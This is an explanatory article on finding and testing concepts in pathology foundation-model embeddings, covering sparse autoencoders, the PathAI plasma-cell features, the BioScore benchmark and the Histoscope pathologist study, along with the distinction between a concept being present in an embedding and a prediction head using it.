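# Finding concepts in pathology foundation models, and testing whether the models use them

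## What a pathology encoder produces, and three claims about a concept in it

A pathology foundation model is a large neural network that turns images of stained tissue into vectors, which are lists of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it once on a very large set of slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. Other researchers then build much smaller models that use these vectors to detect tumours, predict mutations or estimate how long patients will live. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested one such network, UNI, on 33 tasks that ranged from outlining cells to sorting slides into 108 types of cancer.

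The vectors work well for prediction, but nobody can tell what their numbers mean by reading them. UNI's 1,024 numbers probably encode a good deal about nuclei, glands and inflammation, and perhaps also the brand of scanner. Interpretability researchers search the vectors for concepts, which are tissue properties that a person can name, such as the density of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) or a fold in the tissue. Most of the difficulty is in finding out whether a prediction depends on a concept, because a concept can be present in the vector without having any effect on the prediction.

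*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of 37 experts convened by the cancer society ESMO rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Testing which concepts a predictor uses also bears on generalisability, because a predictor that relies on one scanner's colour cast may do well at the hospital that supplied its training slides and fail at the next.

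### From a slide to a prediction

A laboratory cuts a thin section from a biopsy or surgical specimen, mounts it on glass and stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours nuclei blue and the material around them pink. A scanner then photographs the slide. At 20× magnification, one pixel covers half a micrometre, and the image can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side (Tamura, Zhang and colleagues, *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*). This is far too big for a network to process whole, so software finds the tissue, discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into small squares called patches. For UNI's slide-level tests, Chen and colleagues used patches of 256 by 256 pixels, about an eighth of a millimetre across, and shrank them to 224 by 224.

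The encoder (the foundation model itself) takes one patch at a time. UNI and the other encoders described below are vision transformers, networks that divide each patch into a grid of small squares, make a vector called a token for each square, and exchange information between the tokens over many layers. UNI's squares are 16 pixels wide, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. One extra token, the class token, doesn't correspond to any square and summarizes the patch. The encoder's final output is the embedding, and encoders differ in how they assemble it. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) defines the embedding of its encoder, Virchow, as the class token joined to the average of the 256 other tokens. The class token and the average each supply 1,280 of the embedding's 2,560 numbers.

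A second model, the head, makes the prediction. For a single patch a logistic regression often suffices:

p = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the embedding, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so the encoder stays frozen.

Whole slides are harder, because the label usually covers the entire slide ("tumour present") and nobody has marked the patches that justify it. Multiple-instance learning treats the slide as a bag of patches with one label, so the head has to pool the patch embeddings. Averaging them all, the obvious method, works poorly when the tumour is small. Tamura and colleagues compared pooling methods on Camelyon16, a benchmark of 399 lymph-node slides in which metastases fill only a small part of the tissue, and averaging consistently came last. Max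 pooling, which uses the strongest responses among the patches, reached a median AUC of 0.9988 with UNI embeddings (AUC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The standard method is attention pooling, which Chen and colleagues used for all their slide-level tasks. A small network gives each patch i a score sᵢ, and a normalising step turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

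aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The slide's vector is the weighted sum of the patch vectors hᵢ (the embeddings, usually after a learned compression). With a linear final layer the slide's score is then

S = Σᵢ aᵢ (w·hᵢ) + b

so each patch contributes its attention weight times its own evidence.

### UNI, Virchow, CONCH and their successors

UNI and Virchow were both trained with a method called DINOv2. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, on differently cropped and recoloured views of the same patch, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. Some squares in the student's view are blank, and the student must predict the teacher's tokens for those squares. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's past weights. The training uses no diagnoses, other labels or text, so nothing ties a part of the embedding to a concept that a pathologist would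 recognise. Anything the two views share can help the student match the teacher, including traces of the stain or scanner that remain after the recolouring.

| Encoder | Training data | Parameters | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100 million patches, 100,426 H&E slides | 303 million | 1,024 |
| UNI2-h | over 200 million patches, over 300,000 slides, H&E and antibody stains | 681 million | 1,536 |
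| Virchow | 2 billion patches, 1,488,550 H&E slides | 632 million | 2,560 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides, H&E and antibody stains | 632 million | 2,560 |
| CONCH | 1.17 million image–caption pairs, plus 16 million patches | about 90 million (image encoder) | 512 |

Later papers misreport these figures, mostly by mixing up versions. UNI's own paper reports 100,130,900 images from two Boston hospitals and a tissue consortium, and *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models* (2024) lists its embedding at 1,024 numbers. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) gives a figure of over 200 million patches for "UNI" and cites the original model's paper, but the comparison used version 2. The mix-up probably started with MahmoodLab's *UNI2-h* model card, which lists the old paper as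 the new model's reference. The card also gives the number of slides as over 350,000 in one place and over 300,000 in another. The length of the embedding shows which version of UNI a study used, but this check doesn't work for Virchow, because both versions give 2,560 numbers if the class token is joined to the average.

Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024), in *Virchow2*, trained the model on more slides than Virchow and at four magnifications, from 5× to 40×. They also changed DINOv2 where its assumptions about photographs fail for tissue. The standard recipe stretches crops to a fixed size, which distorts the shape of cells, so they cut crops from a larger field and resized them less. The recipe also spreads embeddings out with a term that rewards the logarithm of the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour, so the penalty goes to infinity as that distance goes to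 zero. Near-duplicates are rare among photographs but common among tissue patches, and the term would force these similar patches apart. They replaced it with a density estimate whose penalty stays bounded.

The origin of the Virchow2 data is somewhat unclear. The paper describes the slides as coming from institutions around the world, while Paige, the company behind the model, lists them as coming from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Both may be true, since outside hospitals send slides there for consultation. Paige's *Foundation Models* page also counts 3 million H&E slides and 400,000 with antibody stains, which add up to 3.4 million rather than 3.1 million.

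CONCH differs in that its training involves language. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a text decoder, according to *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025), and it learned from 1.17 million pairs of pathology images and captions. *A Survey on Computational Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) also lists 16 million patches from 21,000 slides as training data. Part of the training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A user can then embed a phrase such as "dense lymphocytic infiltrate" and measure how close a patch's embedding is to it, without any labelled examples.

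A text encoder is useful for finding concepts, but the results depend heavily on how the caption is worded. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested seven models with ten different captions each, and CONCH's balanced accuracy varied the most, by up to 26% depending on the caption. Concepts can also be named without a text encoder. The method in *CAPTOR* (2026) sorts the output of a frozen encoder into recurring "visual words" and names each by counting the caption terms that appear with it. In a breast-cancer test, the names from counting scored 0.497 for overlap with the annotated tissue (1 is perfect), compared with 0.495 when CONCH's text encoder named the same visual words. With either method, the names reflect how captions are written. Pathologists write "tumor" for a whole lesion, including supporting tissue, so a direction with that name may cover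 much more than tumour cells.

As of late 2026, two of these encoders have official replacements. Hugging Face's *Model Card for UNI* names UNI2 as the successor, and Paige's *Model card for Virchow* directs readers to Virchow2. Bioptimus' own *H-Optimus* documentation claims that the newer H-Optimus-1, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on over a million slides, ranked first on the public PathBench leaderboard in May 2026. *DaX* (2026), another newer encoder, starts from DINOv3, the next version of the training method, and covers magnifications from 2.5× to 20× continuously. Much of the published work on concepts still concerns UNI, CONCH and Virchow2, and its findings do not automatically apply to other encoders because each one arranges its embedding differently.

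### Why the numbers resist reading

There is little reason to expect a single number in an embedding to track one concept, such as lymphocytes or necrosis (dead tissue). A linear head can use a concept equally well along any direction in the embedding space, whether or not that direction lines up with an axis. If we apply the same rotation R to every embedding z and to the head's weights w, each prediction stays exactly the same, because (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z.

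The other problem is that tissue has many more nameable properties than an embedding has dimensions. A network can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, an embedding of just two numbers can hold three concepts at angles of 120 degrees: lymphocytes at (1, 0), necrosis at (−0.5, 0.87) and folds at (−0.5, −0.87). A patch with necrosis alone scores 1 along the necrosis direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a head that treats positive scores as present classifies it correctly. The scheme fails when all three concepts occur together, because their vectors cancel to zero, but it works as long as most concepts are absent from most patches. The first number in this embedding goes up with lymphocytes and down with both necrosis and folds, while the second goes up with necrosis and down with folds. Researchers call such dimensions polysemantic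 because neither stands for a single concept.

Real encoders offer only indirect evidence of this. Tamura and colleagues found that the 512 numbers in CONCH's embedding correlate with one another across patches. They then spread the embedding over 2,048 units with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the correlations mostly shrank. This is consistent with entangled concepts, but it is weak evidence, because units that are zero on most patches tend to correlate little whatever they respond to. Vorontsov and colleagues report a more encouraging result from the directions of greatest variation in Virchow's tokens on images of colorectal cancer. In two example images, the leading direction picked out malignant epithelial cells, so a direction can be interpretable even where single numbers are not.

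Attention heatmaps avoid the embedding. They colour each patch of a slide by its weight aᵢ, so a pathologist can see where the weight went. Even as maps of location, they have two limits. First, the weights add up to one within each slide, so ten equally suspicious patches get about 0.1 each and a thousand get about 0.001 each, although the second patient has a hundred times as much tumour. Tamura and colleagues object to the heatmaps because this prevents comparing weights across slides. Second, a large weight need not mean a large effect, as *Emerging AI approaches for cancer spatial omics* (Noorbakhsh, Foroughi pour and Chuang, 2025) points out about attention in general. In the formula for S, a patch contributes aᵢ(w·hᵢ), which can be zero or negative even when aᵢ is large.

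Even if the map highlights the right patch, it cannot show which property of the patch mattered, because a single colour covers the nuclei, supporting tissue, a few lymphocytes, a certain shade of pink and some blur. Heatmaps built from gradients (how fast the output changes with each pixel) are finer-grained but have the same problem, and Innani and colleagues add that the gradient signal is correlational and shifts with scanner, stain and institution. Blanking out a region and observing the output is a real intervention on the region, but it cannot separate the properties inside it, and it introduces a grey square, which does not occur in tissue.

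### Present, credited, used

Vorontsov and colleagues built a cancer detector on Virchow embeddings and had a pathologist review its mistakes. Precancerous lesions made up 53.2% of the false alarms. Preparation artefacts (crushed cells, blur and folds) were the next largest group, at 17.0%. A fold is where the section has doubled over on the glass, which makes the tissue look darker and more crowded than it is. One can make three different claims about a fold.

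The fold is *present* in the embedding if the vector alone is enough to distinguish folded patches from flat ones. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled patches and tested on slides not used in training. An explanation *credits* the fold if a method for dividing up the prediction, such as Shapley values, assigns the fold a share. The detector *uses* the fold if changing the fold, and nothing else about the tissue, changes the detector's output.

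A toy case shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose an embedding records two things, c for abnormal-looking nuclei and f for a fold, and the head computes 2c. A probe will easily find the fold, but the head gives it no weight. Now suppose an explanation estimates the fold's contribution by replacing the patch with typical flat ones. Flat patches also look less crowded, so c falls along with f, the score drops, and the explanation wrongly attributes the drop to the fold. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the head computes 2c + f but the explanation uses a list of concepts that omits folds, the explanation gives the fold no credit even though the head uses it, and may attribute the fold's effect to a listed concept that tends to occur with it.

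The pathologist's tally does not show that the model uses the concept either. Folded slides may have been prepared in a hurry and be difficult for other reasons. The 17.0% is a good reason to run an experiment that changes only the fold, though keeping everything else fixed is the hard part of any causal test.

Innani and colleagues make a related distinction between "causal validity", whether perturbing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability", whether the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. Causal validity is close to the claim that the model uses a concept. Causability concerns the reader of the explanation, and a pathologist can approve of a plausible explanation even when the head relies on something else.

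"The model" may mean the encoder or the head, so it also matters which one a claim is about. Presence is a property of the encoder's output, while use, in most pathology studies, is a property of a head, and one encoder can serve hundreds of heads. Vorontsov and colleagues trained a tissue classifier for colorectal slides on colour-corrected images and then tested it without the correction. Its weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by only 0.005, so that head evidently relies little on stain colour. The embedding may still contain a lot of information about stain colour, and another head could learn to use it if trained on data in which one hospital supplied most of the tumours. A head cannot use information that the embedding has lost, so use by a head does entail presence, though possibly in a form that a linear probe would miss.

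Experiments that edit the embedding directly show what the head does with an altered vector, but not whether the encoder would ever produce that vector from real tissue.

With attention pooling, the head has two parts, so a fold can change either a patch's evidence, w·hᵢ, or its attention weight, aᵢ. For example, a folded patch may provide no evidence for or against cancer but still receive a large attention weight. Because the attention weights add up to one, every other patch then counts for less, and the slide's score may fall below the threshold despite a small tumour elsewhere. The fold can therefore change the diagnosis even if it has no effect on w·hᵢ.

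## The PathAI study: a sparse autoencoder on a pathology encoder

To test whether a head uses a concept, researchers first have to find the concept in the embedding. PathAI, a company in Boston, made an early attempt on its own encoder. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) first studied the raw numbers of the embedding in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings*. Later that year, the group trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on those numbers and found features that rise and fall with the number of lymphocytes and plasma cells in a patch. (Plasma cells are the immune cells that release antibodies.) This finding is easy to over-interpret because of how an SAE arrives at its features.

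### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

The method comes from research on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, start from the assumption that a network's internal vector x is roughly a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one that stays the same for every input. The activation fᵢ is zero or positive and gives the amount of that direction in a given input, while b is a constant offset. In pathology, x is the embedding of a patch, and researchers hope that each direction represents one tissue property. There are more directions than numbers in x, but only a few are active on any one patch.

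An SAE learns the directions and the activations together, from embeddings alone. It has an encoder of its own, a much simpler thing than the pathology encoder, which computes the activations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W_e has one row of weights per feature, and b_e holds one threshold per feature. The SAE's decoder then rebuilds the embedding:

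x̂ = W_d f + b

The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ. Every feature therefore has two parts, a row of W_e that determines when it fires and a column of W_d that it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over many patches. The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum of the activations is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

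Without the L1 penalty, more than one combination of directions can reconstruct the same embedding perfectly. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1.2, 1.6) is 2 times the third direction, but it is also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The activations sum to 2 for the single direction and 2.8 for the pair. If the third direction has activation t, the other two need activations of 1.2 − 0.6t and 1.6 − 0.8t, so the sum is 2.8 − 0.4t. This falls until t reaches 2 and the other two activations are zero, so the penalty selects the third direction alone.

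The penalty only works if the directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The sparsest description may be wrong. Suppose the first direction stands for lymphocytes, the second for plasma cells, and the patch contains both. The SAE will activate the third feature, which stands for the combination, instead of the first two. If the two cell types often occur together, as they do in chronic inflammation, the training objective favors creating that third direction.

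### The L1 penalty and TopK

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations it keeps. In the example, let the third feature have activation a. The loss is then (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2, and the SAE reconstructs (1.08, 1.44). The same happens to every active feature, and a larger λ shrinks them more.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore dropped the penalty. Their SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK. The loss is then only the reconstruction error. The user sets the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it, and the remaining activations no longer shrink. On language models, TopK also reconstructed better than the L1 version at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with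 dictionary size.

Suppose that in the toy example the rows of W_e equal the three directions and all offsets are zero. The embedding (1.2, 1.6) then has scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With ReLU alone, all three features fire and their sum is (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct answer. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0 and reconstructs the embedding exactly. An L1-trained SAE has to avoid the overshoot by learning rows that differ from the directions. For instance, if the first row is (1, −0.75), the first feature fires on (1, 0) but gives zero on the third direction, (0.6, 0.8).

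Researchers use both forms on pathology encoders. *SCALE* (2026), a method for counterfactual explanations of whole slides, trains an L1 SAE on UNI2-h. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of activations across a batch of patches. The average is 64 per patch, but a complicated patch can have more and a plain one fewer.

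| Work | Vector | Length | Dictionary | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | inner layer of a small language model | 512 | 4,096 (main run) | L1 |
| Le and colleagues | PLUTO embedding | 384 | 3,072 | L1, λ = 0.004 |
| *SCALE* | UNI2-h embedding | 1,536 | 12,288 | L1 |
| Vilars and colleagues | embeddings of 11 encoders | 768 to 2,560 | 6,144 to 20,480 | TopK over a batch, 64 on average |

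### Dictionary size, dead features and explained variance

All four dictionaries have eight times as many features as the vector has dimensions. This factor is a convention. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 and chose eight for their detailed analysis. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs better, but reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input can reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each input its own direction. For tissue, each feature would then represent an individual patch rather than a concept.

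Part of the dictionary may also be wasted on "dead" features, which are zero on every patch. These features get no training signal, because ReLU is flat below zero, so they tend to stay at zero. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures. They then initialized the SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features missed. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million were dead. Bricken and colleagues had instead periodically reset dead features to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

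A feature is called dead when it has not fired over a given amount of data. Vilars and colleagues apply the second loss to features that have not fired for 10 million samples, which is about eight passes through their 1.29 million training patches. A smaller sample would be less conclusive, because a feature for a rare tumour should not fire on slides without that tumour.

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

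1 − (total ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average embedding. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If the average in the toy example were (0, 0), the shrunken reconstruction would have an error of 0.04 against a squared distance of 4, so it would explain 99% of that patch.

An SAE can score high on explained variance and still lose information that a head needs. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it, and a head may depend on a direction along which they hardly vary. Gao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they replaced a vector inside GPT-4 with its reconstruction from the 16-million-feature SAE. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on a scale where deleting the vector counts as 0% and leaving it alone counts as 100%, but the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained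 with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The score was still high mostly because deleting the vector damages the model's predictions so badly.

The same check can be done in pathology by running the head on x̂ instead of x and seeing whether its accuracy drops. If it does, the dictionary is missing some of the information the head uses for its predictions, and inspecting the features won't reveal that information.

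### From single dimensions to a dictionary

PathAI's encoder, PLUTO, is a ViT-Small, which is small by current standards. Its embedding has 384 numbers, compared with 1,024 for UNI. In the July 2024 version of their preprint, Le and colleagues worked with these numbers directly, using one dataset of pathology images and another that paired images with spatial transcriptomics, a technique that measures which genes are active at each location in the tissue. They reported that the embedding space contains an interpretable representation of cell and tissue morphology and of gene expression, and described the work as the first use of such methods in medical imaging.

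A single raw embedding value can correlate with a concept without representing only that concept. If an embedding encodes plasma cells along a direction that combines several axes, each of those axes will correlate with plasma cells to some degree.

The preprint's December revision, *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), replaces the encoder's raw dimensions with a learned dictionary of 3,072 features. Le and colleagues compare one raw dimension, 148, with one feature, SAE-1736, and also tabulate the dead features. This single comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't show how many other features are equally clean.

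The main result is that individual features correlated strongly with the numbers of plasma cells and of lymphocytes on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of tumours.

The cell counts came from PathExplore, a PathAI model that identifies cells in H&E images, not from manual counting, so each correlation compares the outputs of two networks on the same image. If a dark patch of stain makes PathExplore overcount lymphocytes and also raises the feature's activation, the correlation improves even though the patch contains no additional lymphocytes.

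The other issue is that the best match for any count, chosen from 3,072 features, will look better than it really is. The size of this effect depends on the number of independent observations, and patches from one slide are not independent because they share a patient, a stain and a scanner. Suppose a sample had 10,000 patches from 30 slides. The best of 3,072 unrelated features would reach a correlation of only about 0.04 by chance if every patch were independent, but about 0.6 if the patches within each slide were all alike, leaving just 30 independent observations. The actual chance correlation would be somewhere between the two. Judging a correlation therefore requires knowing how many slides it was computed from, and the best protection is to pick the feature on some slides and test it on others.

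Le and colleagues also repeated the analysis outside TCGA, on slides from CPTAC, another American tumour collection. They report that biologically relevant features emerge there too, but the paper only plots these results and gives no numbers. The replication makes it unlikely that the overall pattern is due to chance. It does less to resolve the problem with PathExplore if the model makes the same mistakes on both collections.

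The PathAI study also tested the features across stains, scanners and encoder layers. According to the abstract, the biological features develop with depth, and the encoder "eventually gained robustness" to non-biological factors such as scanner type. A plasma-cell feature is robust if it behaves the same on two scanners, but the embedding may still contain information about the scanner in other features or in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

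### Do natural-image encoders have these features?

The December version's boldest claim is that the biological features are unique to the pathology encoder. Le and colleagues compared PLUTO with DINO, a model trained without labels on ordinary photographs, and did not find the same representations in DINO. They report the values only in plots, as they do for CPTAC.

Lymphocytes are small, round and dark, and a patch with many of them looks bluer, so the "lymphocyte" feature might only be detecting blue. A photograph model can certainly represent blue, so if it really fails to match the counts, that would suggest that PLUTO's features respond to something more specific.

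Vilars and colleagues have since made a larger and better-controlled comparison, which they call BioScore. They trained SAEs with the same recipe on eight pathology encoders and three natural-image encoders, and they used gene activity instead of predicted cell counts. Their data come from Xenium, an instrument that records the positions of individual RNA transcripts on the same tissue section that the laboratory stains. Active MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 genes, for instance, identify a plasma cell. This measurement doesn't depend on how the cells look, which removes the main weakness of PathExplore's counts.

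The scoring set has 112,056 patches, each 120 micrometres across, from 27 sections of 13 organs. For each of 52 cell identities, Vilars and colleagues mapped how far the marker genes exceed their expected level in each patch. A bigger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, so they sorted each encoder's features into 3,000 groups before searching for the best match to each map. One group from Virchow2, for example, correlates at 0.81 with the map for ovarian carcinoma cells. That figure covers only the sections on which Xenium measured the relevant genes. The number of such sections ranges from 1 to 26 across the 52 identities, with a median of 7.

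Correlation alone proved too lenient because many identities share locations. Immune cells gather together, for example, so one broad "immune" group can match several identities. BioScore subtracts a penalty for this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group correlates at 0.7 with plasma cells, and plasma cells correlate at 0.6 with lymphocytes. If the group tracked only plasma cells, it would still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with lymphocytes, because the two occur together. If the measured value is 0.65, the excess of 0.23 indicates that the group also responds to lymphocytes themselves.

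The penalty is three times the root mean square of these excesses over all the other identities. If there are 30 other identities and this is the only excess, the penalty is about 0.13, which lowers the group's score for plasma cells from 0.7 to 0.57.

The penalty increased the number of different groups that the 52 identities matched from 34–43 to 46–51, depending on the encoder. So a dictionary often contains something more specific than the feature with the highest correlation. This matters for the PathAI result because a general inflammation feature would also correlate strongly with plasma-cell counts.

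Every pathology encoder scored higher (0.299 to 0.371) than every natural-image encoder (0.214 to 0.232). This supports Le and colleagues' broader point that training on tissue brings out biological features. It does not show that the features are "unique", because the natural-image encoders also have matches, though weaker ones. Colour and texture may be enough to partly identify a tumour or a cluster of lymphocytes. The PathAI claim could still be right about plasma cells, since an average over 52 identities could hide the natural-image encoders' total failure on them.

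Vilars and colleagues also compared their ranking of the 11 encoders with one from ordinary supervised probes, using the 27 identities that appear in at least two sections. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Part of this agreement arises because both methods put the three photograph models at the bottom. For the eight pathology encoders, the τ calculated from the published ranks is 0.71.

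Of the benchmark's 52 cell identities, 31 are immune cells, because the Xenium gene panels favour immune genes. The score averages over classes of cell so that immune cells do not dominate it. The benchmark omits fibroblasts and liver cells because no panel measured their main marker genes. It also does not include CONCH among its encoders.

### The 2025 paper and the limits of "monosemantic"

PathAI's follow-up, a 2025 workshop paper called *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, restates the correlations with plasma cells and lymphocytes, the contrast with a natural-image model, the robustness to scanners and the generalisation to an out-of-domain dataset. It retracts none of the earlier findings, but it cautions that SAEs have certain limitations and that "complete monosemanticity" needs more work. The same abstract calls the features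 monosemantic earlier on, so it evidently uses the word to mean something like clean enough to name.

Research on language models has described several ways in which features fail to capture a concept, and each could affect a cell-count feature. One is feature splitting, in which a dictionary has features only for parts of a concept. The standard example is a dictionary with features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. A pathology dictionary might have one feature for lymphocytes among tumour cells and another for lymphocytes in the supporting tissue. Each would correlate moderately with the total count, so a researcher who looked only at the best single feature would underestimate how well the embedding represents lymphocytes. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that larger dictionaries make splitting worse.

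Feature absorption is harder to spot. A general feature stops firing where a more specific one can replace it, because training favours activating one feature over two. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. By analogy, a lymphocyte feature could stop firing inside lymphoid follicles, the dense nests where lymphocytes are most numerous, if the dictionary had a separate follicle feature. Anyone who used it as a lymphocyte detector would then miss the most obvious cases.

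The opposite error is the composite feature from the toy example, where one entry represents two things that tend to occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces all of these failures to the training loss, in which only the reconstruction term is directly connected to the model. The sparsity term reflects a preference for explanations that use few features, which the structure of tissue need not match.

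Correlating features with counts can reveal some of this but can't show for certain what a feature means. One alternative is to show the patches to pathologists, as *Histoscope* does. Another is to train on far more varied tissue, as *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* does for its pan-cancer dictionary.

### What a correlation with a cell count can show

A correlation between a feature and a concept is good evidence that the concept is present in the embedding. The feature's activation is a simple, fixed function of the embedding, a weighted sum followed by a threshold. If the activation tracks plasma cells on slides that weren't used to choose the feature, the embedding must contain information about plasma cells, in a form that a linear head could largely use. The SAE was trained without cell labels, so the information can't have come from outside the embedding. The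 correlation may still be due to something that accompanies plasma cells, such as general inflammation, in which case the embedding represents that instead.

The correlation can't show that a model uses a feature, because it doesn't involve a prediction. For example, the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2 might track plasma cells perfectly. If one hospital trains a head with weights (1, 0), the feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to its score. If another trains a head with weights (0.8, −0.6) on the same embeddings, the feature contributes 2 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0. Deleting the feature would change only the first hospital's prediction, even though the encoder, the dictionary and the correlation with plasma cells are the same for both.

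A feature adds fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score of a linear head with weights w. The correlation with cell counts is evidence about fᵢ, which depends on the feature's row in the SAE's encoder, but not about w·dᵢ, which depends on the feature's column in the decoder and on the head. Even if w·dᵢ were zero for this feature, the second hospital's head could still respond to plasma cells through another feature that carries part of the same information.

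Bricken and colleagues wanted a good dictionary to show both when a feature fires and what happens downstream when its value changes, and they thought the two should be consistent. They also point out that SAE training ignores downstream effects, so those effects can serve as an independent check on the features. Le and colleagues did not change feature values to test their downstream effects, and left this to future work.

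## Histoscope: testing feature meanings with pathologists

PathAI could name its plasma-cell feature because another model had already counted the plasma cells. Most features in a dictionary have no such count, so researchers usually name them by looking at the patches that activate them most strongly. The person who judges the name often also built the dictionary. Mirza Nasir Hossain and three colleagues presented *Histoscope*, an open-source tool, at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, along with a blinded study in which two pathologists judged the names.

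### Ranking features by diagnosis

Histoscope displays the features of a TopK SAE trained on UNI embeddings of patches from SPIDER-colorectal, a dataset of bowel tissue sorted into diagnostic classes. The released SAE, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, has 49,152 features, or 48 per embedding dimension, compared with eight per dimension in PathAI's dictionary. The SAE keeps the 250 strongest activations on each patch, so a feature fires on about one patch in 200 on average.

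The 49,152 features are too many to inspect by eye, so Histoscope ranks them by how well each one picks out a single diagnostic class. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it for necrosis, for example, we sort all patches by the feature's activation, strongest first. At each necrosis patch we note the precision, which is the share of patches up to and including that one that show necrosis, and then we average these values. If three of ten patches show necrosis and they rank first, second and fifth, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the AUPRC is about 0.87. A perfect feature scores 1. In a large collection, a feature unrelated to the class scores about as much as the class's share of the patches.

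AUPRC is stricter than AUC when the class is rare. For example, a set of 1,000 patches might have 100 of the class "inflammation", 100 of the class "tumour" and 800 of other classes. If dense lymphocytes are present in all the inflammation and tumour patches and in no others, a feature that responds to them could rank those 200 patches at the top in mixed order. Its AUC for inflammation would be 0.94, because it ranks 800 of the 900 other patches below all the inflammation patches. Its AUPRC would be only about 0.5, because half of the top 200 patches are tumour.

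This feature detects one thing, which occurs in two diagnoses. If the scoring is based on diagnostic classes, its score will be lower even though nothing is wrong with the feature.

### What the two pathologists found

Histoscope labels features as monosemantic or polysemantic, evidently based on how much one class dominates. The pathologists looked at panels of patches and judged for themselves whether each panel showed a single concept.

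| Histoscope's label | Pathologists: monosemantic | Pathologists: not monosemantic |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic (50 features) | 50 | 0 |
| Polysemantic (38 features) | 32 | 6 |

The pathologists confirmed all 50 features labeled "monosemantic", but they also judged 32 of the 38 labeled "polysemantic" to be monosemantic. Hossain and colleagues explain that most of those 32 captured morphology that appears in several diagnostic classes, as in the lymphocyte example.

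If we take the pathologists' verdicts as correct, Histoscope's automatic label produced no false positives, but it wrongly called 39% of the 82 accepted features polysemantic. It was right for 56 of the 88 features, while a rule that called every feature monosemantic would have been right for 82. The label still carries some information, because if it were unrelated to the verdicts, the chance that all six rejected features would fall among the 38 labelled "polysemantic" would be about 0.5%. A high score is therefore a good sign that a feature is monosemantic, but a low score is only weak evidence that it isn't.

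Filtering a dictionary by the label would therefore discard many of the features that matter most for later experiments. A feature that fires on every tumour patch and nowhere else might respond to the nuclei, the shape of the glands, or the colours produced by a scanner that digitised most of the tumours. A feature that fires on lymphocytes across several diagnoses is easier to distinguish from the diagnosis.

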